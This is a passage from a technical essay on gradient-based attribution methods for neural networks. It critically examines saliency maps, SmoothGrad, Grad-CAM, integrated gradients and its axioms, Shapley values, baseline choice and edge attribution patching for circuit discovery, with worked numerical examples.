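The sign is dropped because absolute values can give clearer pictures, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign there depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, they consider the sign informative. They also cap the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Software often also rescales each map to its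 own range, so equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal derivatives.

### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient saliency maps of deep networks tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the background. One possible cause is that the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studies this in ReLU networks with random weights. The gradient of such a network is a sum over the paths from input to output whose neurons are all on, and each of these paths contributes the product of its weights. The analysis assumes that half of each layer's neurons are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both of any two inputs. Each additional layer therefore halves the share of one input's contributing paths that also contribute for the other. As a result, the correlation between the two gradients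 falls as 1/2^L over L layers, reaching about 0.001 after ten layers.

Residual networks, in which extra connections add a layer's input to its output, are much less affected. With suitable rescaling between layers, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate typical values of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how much the rescaling shrinks each layer's own contribution. They saw the same contrast on small photographs with convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small sets of weights at every position of an image. At 50 layers, the gradients for different photographs had lost their common structure in the plain network but kept it in the residual one.

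This analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It also covers pairs of typical inputs. Two nearly identical photographs would share far more than a quarter of their active neurons, so the formula does not show how quickly a map changes near a single image.

Smilkov and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a trained network, Inception v3. They gradually added noise to a photograph, but so little that the first and last versions looked identical, and the network classified every version correctly. Yet one pixel's three colour derivatives fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. This is only one pixel in one photograph, but it shows that the problem can remain after training.

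Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average logit, so as n grows, the result approaches the exact gradient of a different function, the logit averaged over noisy copies of the image.

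The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a derivative of 11 at x = 0, but the derivative drops to −9 within a step of about 0.003. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed function has a slope of almost exactly 1. For a step of 0.1, the plain derivative predicts a rise of 1.1 and the smoothed one a rise of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.095. For a step of 0.0001, the predictions are 0.0011 and 0.0001, and the true rise is 0.0011. The smoothed derivative is therefore accurate for the larger step and the plain derivative for the smaller one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes SmoothGrad's maps as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient, but for functions like this one the loss of precision is more than slight. A program that takes absolute values of the gradients before averaging them would return about 6.4 here, which is not the gradient of either function at 0.

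Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples, so a map takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. They judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 images and found that SmoothGrad highlighted objects more coherently than plain gradients did. They allow that this may be because the noise affects some textures more than others. A map that fits the object better does not necessarily describe the network better, because the network may depend on scattered background pixels.

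Random noise also pushes pixels out of the valid range. A fully black pixel falls below the minimum value in half of the samples, and such values never occurred in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these samples and puts their share at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

### Identical probabilities, different maps

A more basic objection is that a logit's gradient can change without changing the network's probabilities, even if the network is perfectly smooth. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This adds ∇g, which can be anything, to each logit's gradient. The probabilities stay the same for every possible image because the network divides each exponentiated logit by the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so the factor e^g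 cancels.

For example, suppose the gradient over two pixels is (3, 0) for the "cat" logit and (1, 0) for the "dog" logit. Adding 100 times the second pixel's brightness to both logits changes their gradients to (3, 100) and (1, 100). The map for "cat" now shows mainly the second pixel, even though that pixel doesn't affect the choice between cat and dog.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits because they wanted to concentrate on the class itself. In a related method, which searches for an image with the highest possible class score, they noticed that a class's probability can rise merely because the other logits fall. But the classification depends only on how the logits compare, so a single logit doesn't determine it.

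The shift does not affect the gradient of the training loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this gradient is close to zero when the network is confident, so random irregularities can dominate it. The shift does not affect the difference between two logits either, and the gradient of that difference does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

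Training does not directly penalise a function shared by all the logits, so it is puzzling that ordinary networks produce recognisable maps. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that a logit behaves like the logarithm of a probability density over images of its class. Its gradient would point towards more typical images of the class, and the map for "cat" would reflect what cats look like more than how the network distinguishes them from dogs.

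To test this, they trained variants of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One variant had an extra training term that pulled the implied density towards the real data, a second had a term that pushed it away, and a third penalised large gradients. They then set the pixels with the smallest derivatives to the image's average colour and measured accuracy. The first and third variants did best and the second did worst. Surprisingly, when they blanked pixels in the unmodified network's input images, maps from the first and third variants were better for identifying the pixels it could do without than its own map was.

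This fits the hypothesis, since a map that reflects typical images could work for several networks trained on the same data. But any map that locates the object well would do well in this test if the background is not needed. Also, a separate classifier recognised images generated from the gradient-penalised network more often (80%) than those from the density-trained one (73%), although the gradient penalty did not target the density. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation except in networks trained in one of these two ways. Such training lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% or 72.2%, depending on the method. The shift argument alone does not justify such strong advice, because taking the difference between two logits removes the shift.

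### Whether large derivatives mark the evidence

People usually assume that pixels with larger derivatives in a gradient saliency map matter more to the prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this by ranking each image's pixels by the size of their derivatives. They made one dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, trained new networks on each, and compared their accuracy. If the assumption holds, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

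For a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, they did. On pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the *bottom* pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. Networks trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them, passed the test on all four datasets. But the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used.

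Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradient saliency maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the effect *feature leakage*, because a map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

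They prove that this can happen even in an ideal case. Each input in their simplified dataset consists of d blocks, and one of the first d/2 contains a signal that gives the label. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size on all of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. In an experiment with ten single-number blocks, a trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

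Suppose a model adds up the first five positions of its input, and the input is 1 in the third position and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is correctly 1 at each of the five positions, because a small increase in any of them would raise the score. But only the third position produced the current score. This leakage onto the other four positions is expected when someone uses sensitivities to measure what each position contributed.

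The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every position. Subtracting 0.35 from all five positions would change the simple sum from 1 to −0.75, so a network that uses this sum would give the wrong answer. A network that treats values between −0.35 and 0.35 as zero in each position would still be correct, and its derivative is zero at the four empty positions. On this account, the map improves because the network has changed, so a clean map from an adversarially trained network can't be used to interpret an ordinary one. Shah and colleagues leave open how the effect arises in general.

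Srinivas, Bordt and colleagues (2023) propose a broader explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* If a network responds less to changes that make an image unlike real images than to changes that keep it realistic, its gradient must lie mostly along the realistic changes. They found this pattern in networks made robust by adversarial training and by two other methods. This explains why such gradients look meaningful to people, but a network can have such a gradient and still rely on the wrong part of a realistic image.

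Two later papers interpret feature leakage differently. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) both find leakage in attribution maps for BlockMNIST. The 2026 paper computes its maps with integrated gradients, and its network was 99.17% accurate before correction. Both papers treat the leakage as a sign that the network is at fault for relying on the meaningless pattern, and they change the network to reduce the leakage. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' finding that blanking the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. Both could be partly right, since a logit can change considerably without changing the predicted class. Measuring the difference between the two logits before and after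 blanking would show how much the network relies on the pattern.

### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Some of the best-known heatmaps use backpropagation but do not show derivatives with respect to the input. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides remedies for noisy maps into those that add noise, as SmoothGrad does, and those that alter backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation alters it at the ReLUs. An ordinary backward pass lets the signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. DeconvNet, an earlier method, lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, and Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet otherwise matches the gradient. Guided Backpropagation lets the signal through only if both conditions hold.

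The small network F = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 2) shows the difference. A signal of +1 reaches the first neuron and a signal of −1 reaches the second.

| Backward rule | At (−1, −1) | At (0.5, 0.25) | At (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

At (2, 1), no small change to the input affects the output, because the two neurons cancel. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative signal and returns (1, 1), which is not the output's rate of change in any direction. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it tended to fail on uniform backgrounds and was worst at separating two objects in one photograph. It also did badly in tests that randomise the network's weights.

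*Grad-CAM* uses true derivatives, but with respect to the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last. Such a layer produces several grids of numbers, called channels. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the logit's derivative over all positions to get a weight. At each position, it multiplies every channel's activation by that channel's weight, adds the products, and replaces negative totals with zero. If two channels have activations of 3 and 2 at some position and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the result there is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

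Grad-CAM multiplies activations by derivatives, so it is closer to an attribution than to a sensitivity. But because it averages the derivatives, its values need not add up to any particular total. The map is also coarse. If the layer has 7 by 7 positions and the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging the map smoothly adds no detail. *Guided Grad-CAM*, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* describes it, multiplies this map by the one from Guided Backpropagation. The fine detail therefore comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation's altered backward pass.

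### What a gradient map can be trusted to show

The brightest pixels in a saliency map often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used this to enter a contest in which programs had to label photographs and draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's, then had a segmentation program divide the image by colour. In 46.4% of cases, none of their five guesses had both the correct label and the correct box. The winner failed in 29.9% of cases and their own entry from the previous year in 50.0%, but both of those, unlike the saliency method, had learned from drawn boxes. The maps therefore contain information about the object's location, though the segmentation program also contributed to the result, and finding the object does not establish that the network relied on it.

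The signed gradient is better evidence than the map for a claim about the network. It gives the first-order effect of any sufficiently small change to this image on the chosen output, and running the network on the changed image can confirm it. This result may not hold even for very similar images. Srinivas and Fleuret, and also Sarpong and Commey, note that slight changes to an input can greatly alter its map while the prediction stays the same.

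Suppose an auditor sees a bright patch in a saliency map, over the label that a hospital's scanner printed on an X-ray. If the map shows the gradient of the difference between two diagnoses' logits, some small change to the label would change that difference. The auditor can't infer how much the label contributed to the output, or what the output would be without it. A dark patch wouldn't show that the label is irrelevant either, because the output may be saturated there.

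## Integrated gradients: contributions measured against a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x is the only input and so must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

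Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. The method *gradient times input* gives feature i the score

(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i,

where x′ is the baseline, usually zero. The scores add up to a first-order estimate, made at the input, of how much the output would fall on the way back to the baseline. Here the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0, and the true fall is 1.

The estimate is exact for a ReLU network without biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the slope stays the same from zero to the input. The network 4h₁ + 5h₂ from the first section has no biases. Its gradient at (3, 1) is (4, −4), so the scores are 12 and −4, which add up to the logit of 8. The biases in f make its flat part possible.

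### From slopes to a total

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With baseline 0 and input 2, the slope of f is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the total increase in f from the baseline to the input.

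The contributions always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. This follows from the definition of a directional derivative. Let φ(α) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. Its rate of change, φ′(α), is the directional derivative along x − x′, which is the dot product Σ (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating φ′ from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), or f(x) − f(x′). The dot product has one term per feature, and integrating each term separately gives exactly IG_i, so the IG_i sum to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness is the exact link between the two quantities of the first section, because the attribution is a sum of sensitivities collected along a line. It also holds for every curved path from x′ to x, so the total can't be used to judge whether the split among features is a good one.

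Kinks in the output complicate the proof, which originally assumed only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its contributions would add up to 0 instead of 1. Their corrected theorem requires that the output change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, which is true of ReLU networks, and that the gradient exist at almost every point *on the line* from the baseline to the input.

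The condition on the line fails, for example, for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the whole line lies on a kink. A program that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gives all the credit to x₂ if it computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. The attributions add up to the correct total of 1 in both cases.

### One input, three baselines

The small network F, whose output is x + y up to a ceiling of 2, is saturated at (2, 1), so gradient times input gives (0, 0) there. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the sum rises from 0 to 3 and reaches the ceiling two-thirds of the way along. Both average slopes are therefore 2/3, and the contributions are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. Other baselines give other answers:

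| Baseline | Output at baseline | Contribution of x | Contribution of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these are correct. The baseline (0, 1) differs from the input only in x, so the contribution of x is the effect of raising x from 0 to 2 while y stays at 1. The contributions for the baseline (2, 0) are zero because raising y from 0 to 1 has no effect when x is already 2. From (0, 0) both features change, so the method has to divide their joint effect between them.

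Higgs and colleagues consider an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes the question clear. That seems right, if whoever shows the heatmap also shows the baseline. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report both the baseline and the path because, they argue, every attribution method relies on such assumptions.

### The axioms as premises

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad score came from the attribution method, a flaw in the network or an unnatural test image. The axioms are premises, so someone who rejects one can reject the method too.

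The Sensitivity axiom rules out plain gradients, as f shows. Integrated gradients satisfies the first part of the axiom because features equal to their baseline values get zero credit, so the one feature that changed gets credit for the whole difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies this part of the axiom. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that this is true only for methods that, like integrated gradients, give no credit to unchanged features, which completeness alone does not guarantee.

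*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same contributions. Gradients depend only on the function, so integrated gradients qualifies. DeepLIFT, a rival method, does not. It replaces each neuron's slope with a ratio, the neuron's change in output since the baseline divided by its change in input. Take these two networks, which agree for all non-negative inputs:

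ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂).

At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both the single ReLU and the nested pair. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the single ReLU but 2 and −1 for the nested pair. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar pair and object that training might produce either version by accident. The objection is a good one if the question is about the inputs, but much weaker if the question is how a network computes its output, because the implementation is then what is being studied. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the components behind a language model's behaviour, uses similar ratios from layer-wise relevance propagation and reports that they match the effects of real activation swaps better than gradients do.

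*Linearity* means that the contributions to a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of the contributions to each. An analyst can therefore compute contributions for two logits separately and subtract them to explain the difference between the logits. Contributions to a probability can't be obtained by combining logit contributions in this way, because probabilities are not linear in the logits.

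Completeness makes it meaningful to add up the contributions of a group of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. They say such a breakdown matters when people use the number itself and not just the top label, as with insurance premiums.

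The last axiom is *symmetry*. Two features must get equal contributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. For the function x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrating along the straight line gives each feature 1/2. Integrating along the curve x₂ = x₁² gives them 1/3 and 2/3, which violates symmetry.

### What the axioms prove

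The original paper argued in two steps that these axioms lead to integrated gradients. It first claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of the Sensitivity axiom. It then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later authors found that both claims are false as stated but can be repaired.

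The claim about path methods rests on a theorem from economics, in which the function is the cost of meeting several customers' demands and the contributions are their shares of the bill. In that setting, costs never fall as demand rises, and no share is negative. A logit can fall as an input rises, so contributions to it must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the axioms then also permit paths that double back. For x₁x₂, one such path starts at (0, 0) and visits (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) before ending at (1, 1). The contributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as they should, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative contribution even though raising it never lowers the output here.

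They fix this by adding one more axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no contribution be negative if moving features from baseline to input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the permitted methods are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves only towards its input value. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks.

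Symmetry applies only when two interchangeable features start equal and end equal, so it does not rule out every curved path. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in that case and bends in others. Their formula sometimes bends the path too far for it to be monotone. For example, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ first falls below zero. A smaller bend would avoid this. Lerma and Lucas admit that their construction is artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines.

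*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the gap with *affine scale invariance*, which requires that contributions stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Rescaling every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1 gives all features the same start and end values. Symmetry then forces a straight path, which stays straight when the rescaling is undone. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that uses a single monotone path and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

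The words "a single" matter here because an average over several paths, such as the Shapley method, can satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove versions that do not assume a single path, but these need stronger premises. One is *proportionality*, which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, contributions from a zero baseline must be proportional to the feature values. F depends only on x + y, so its contributions at (2, 1) would have to be in the ratio 2 to 1, as 4/3 and 2/3 are. They concede that this premise looks more natural for dividing the return on a joint investment than for explaining a network, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

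### The Shapley method

The Shapley method switches features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For F at (2, 1), switching x first gives contributions of 2 for x and 0 for y, and switching y first gives 1 for each. The averages are 3/2 for x and 1/2 for y, compared with 4/3 and 2/3 for integrated gradients.

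For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, the methods disagree more sharply. x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. In the Shapley method, whichever feature is switched last gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Raising x₂ above 3 doesn't change the output, which supports assigning it 0, but setting x₂ to zero removes the entire output, which supports giving it some credit.

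The same function shows a weakness of integrated gradients, which attributes the whole output to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or max functions, tiny changes in the input can change the contributions this abruptly. They can bound how fast the contributions change if the gradient itself changes gradually. The Shapley contributions for the minimum are half each at both points.

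Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend integrated gradients with the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2). Integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁, because x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product. The Shapley method again splits the output equally, which they consider naive. But here too, setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so an equal split is at least as reasonable for someone who cares about the effect of removing a feature.

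The case for the Shapley method is stronger when features can only be 0 or 1. On such data, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ are the same function. At (1, 1), integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature for x₁x₂ but 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂ for x₁²x₂, because it uses gradients at values like 0.5 that the features never take. The Shapley method evaluates the function only where every feature is 0 or 1, so it attributes 1/2 to each feature in both cases.

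The main objection to switching features one at a time and averaging over every order is the amount of computation. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features and 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough for integrated gradients. They also suspect that images with only some pixels switched are unlike anything in the training data.

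### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. The near-zero output makes the contributions add up to roughly the output itself. The no-signal requirement excludes a photograph of a microscope altered imperceptibly to bring its elephant score to zero. They use a black image for photographs and an all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word. No word has the all-zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance.

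A black baseline makes every black pixel's contribution exactly zero, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. This is a problem when black pixels matter to the output, as they may when a network recognises a blackbird. The map also depends on how the data encode black, which the constant-shift test exploits. A common response is to average the contributions over several baselines, such as black and white, or over a sample of training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these averages add up to the output minus the *average* output of the baselines, which is a modified form of completeness. For the three baselines in the table above, the averages are 7/9 for x and 2/9 for y. Their total of 1 is the output of 2 minus the average baseline output of 1. Each average combines three comparisons, and I would not expect many readers to be asking about all three at once.

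Averages can also be poor baselines. Higgs and colleagues note that a physical system may never reach its mean state, which is common when there are many variables, and a network trained on realistic states has learned nothing reliable about that state.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) links sampling baselines to weighting the slopes along the path. If we draw baselines uniformly at random from the path itself, a slope at fraction α of the way counts only when the baseline lies before it, so its weight is α. Slopes near the input count the most, which brings back some of the saturation problem. For f between 0 and 2, the contribution falls from 1 to 0.25.

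### Points on the path

Even with a sensible baseline, the points between it and the input may be unrealistic. Dimming a photograph gives a darker photograph, but a point halfway between the embeddings of two words usually doesn't correspond to any word. Higgs and colleagues warn that a line between two physically possible states can pass through impossible ones, adding unrealistic sensitivities to the attribution.

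Contributions to a probability are especially prone to this. Suppose there are two classes and the logit lead of one over the other grows linearly from 0 at the black image to 12 at the photograph. A quarter of the way along, the lead is 3 and the probability of the leading class has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. About nine-tenths of the rise in probability therefore comes from images at less than a quarter of normal brightness, so the map mostly shows the network's response to very dark pictures. Contributions to the lead would weight all brightness levels equally.

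Several variants change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where large, erratic gradients add noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews others, including Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and IG², which follows steep gradients to avoid saturated regions. Some use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. The paper's own method splits the image into components by singular value decomposition and adds the structurally important ones first. It doesn't need a generative model.

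One of these methods is designed to find paths with small gradients, and another to find paths with large ones. Completeness doesn't determine which is right, because the contributions have the same total along every path. Linearity is also no longer guaranteed when the path depends on the model. The guided path for the sum of two models may differ from the path for either model alone, so the two models' contributions need not add up to those for the sum.

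### Steps, and what the sum can check

A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at m points, or steps, on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which is highly nonlinear. They advise adding up the contributions, comparing the total with the difference in output, and using more steps if the two don't match.

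The error also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. The original formula takes it at the end. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes it in the middle, which reduces the error from order 1/m to order 1/m² with the same number of gradients, provided the function is smooth. For F between (0, 0) and (2, 1) with 20 steps, both rules give contributions of 1.3 and 0.65, which add up to 1.95 instead of 2 because the kink falls inside a step.

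A wrong total means there is an error, but errors in different features can cancel and leave the total correct. Checking the total also can't detect a path that runs along a kink, as in the earlier example of the maximum. Doubling m and comparing each feature's contribution is a stricter check.

### The same integral over activations

Attribution patching has the same problem with flat regions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) observes that the method's formula is essentially gradient times input, with a second prompt as the baseline. The paper studies edges, the connections between a language model's components, and the version of the method for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP). GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

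*EAP-IG*, the proposed replacement for EAP, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two activations. It also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far an intervention moves the model's whole output distribution away from the original. EAP can't use this measure because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

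But EAP-IG follows a straight line in the embeddings, not in the activations, so it loses completeness. Suppose an activation a = x² produces an output a². As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. Averaging the slope 2a over equal steps of x gives an estimate of 2/3, while equal steps of a give the correct 1. Hanna and colleagues mention a variant that follows a straight line in the activations. It performs about as well, but needs more computation as the model gets deeper. Its path can also pass through activations that no input produces. In the small network, for example, the midpoint between (0, 0) and (3, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), but q is always 0 when p is 1.5.

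*Conductance*, an earlier method, avoids both problems. It moves the input along a line and integrates along the curve that the activation follows. For F between (0, 0) and (2, 1), p contributes 3 and q contributes −1, which add up to 2. Lundstrom and colleagues extended conductance to patches of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the map around the right-hand light. The map shifted to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996.

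### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues judge EAP-IG by the circuits it finds, which are small sets of edges that are supposed to be enough for a task. To test a circuit, they replace the activations on all other edges with those from the second prompt and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On matching verbs to their subjects, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the embeddings to the first layer of ordinary neurons. EAP-IG found that edge. On naming the country for a capital, EAP-IG's circuits retained at least 0.2 more of the performance than EAP's at every size. On the John and Mary task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real swaps quickly passed 0.8.

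EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the real effects than EAP's did, above 0.8 on every task, and agreed better with them on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Surprisingly, its estimates were not consistently closer to the real effects, and its ranking of all the edges was worse. The improvement therefore seems to come from catching a few important edges that EAP misses because their gradient is near zero, and integration does not seem to make the other estimates reliable.

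EAP-IG was still in use in 2026. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for preferring it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that using the divergence as the measure optimises for the same quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit. This improves the scores but makes them less independent as evidence.

Small choices in the procedure can change the circuit almost completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applied seven configurations of these methods to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a task about choosing a later year, two EAP-IG configurations produced circuits that shared only 8.6% of their combined edges. The configurations differed in how they combined scores and what they swapped in. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the John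 and Mary task, every configuration's circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so some of the instability there may reflect bad circuits.

Resampling the prompts also had a large effect. Across models and tasks, two circuits from resampled data shared 56% of their combined edges on average. Some of this variation reflects real differences between prompts, since in GPT-2 Small even the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Changing the strength of the noise that defined the second input also changed the circuit, which is another example of baseline dependence. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80% over at least 100 resamples.

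### Claims that hold for every path

For F at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the claim that x contributed twice as much as y depends on choosing the straight-line path. The weaker claim that x contributed at least as much as y holds on any monotone path, because x always contributes between 1 and 2 of the total of 2. By the theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues, it also holds for every method that satisfies their axioms, including the Shapley method.

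The range shrinks to a single value when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, and it widens as features interact. It can't be computed for all the pixels of a photograph, but trying a few paths and several plausible baselines will show which features keep their rank. Plotting the output along each path shows where most of the change happens. If the inputs there look nothing like real data, the contributions mainly describe the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

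The baseline must also match the question. A claim about how much a feature contributed needs a baseline that the reader accepts as the alternative to the input. If the question concerns only one feature, the baseline should differ from the input in that feature alone. The feature's contribution is then the change in output, which can be computed by running the network twice, without any gradients. Looking for flaws in a network requires little agreement on the baseline. In the molecule study, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical contributions in one network, and traced this to a flaw in its architecture.

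## Whether attributions predict how the output would change

Many people who see a positive attribution conclude that raising the feature would raise the output. An applicant who learns that "years in current job" contributed +5 to a credit score might decide to stay another year. The conclusion doesn't follow, even for a model with a single input. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and two functions:

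f(t) = t, and g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after it.

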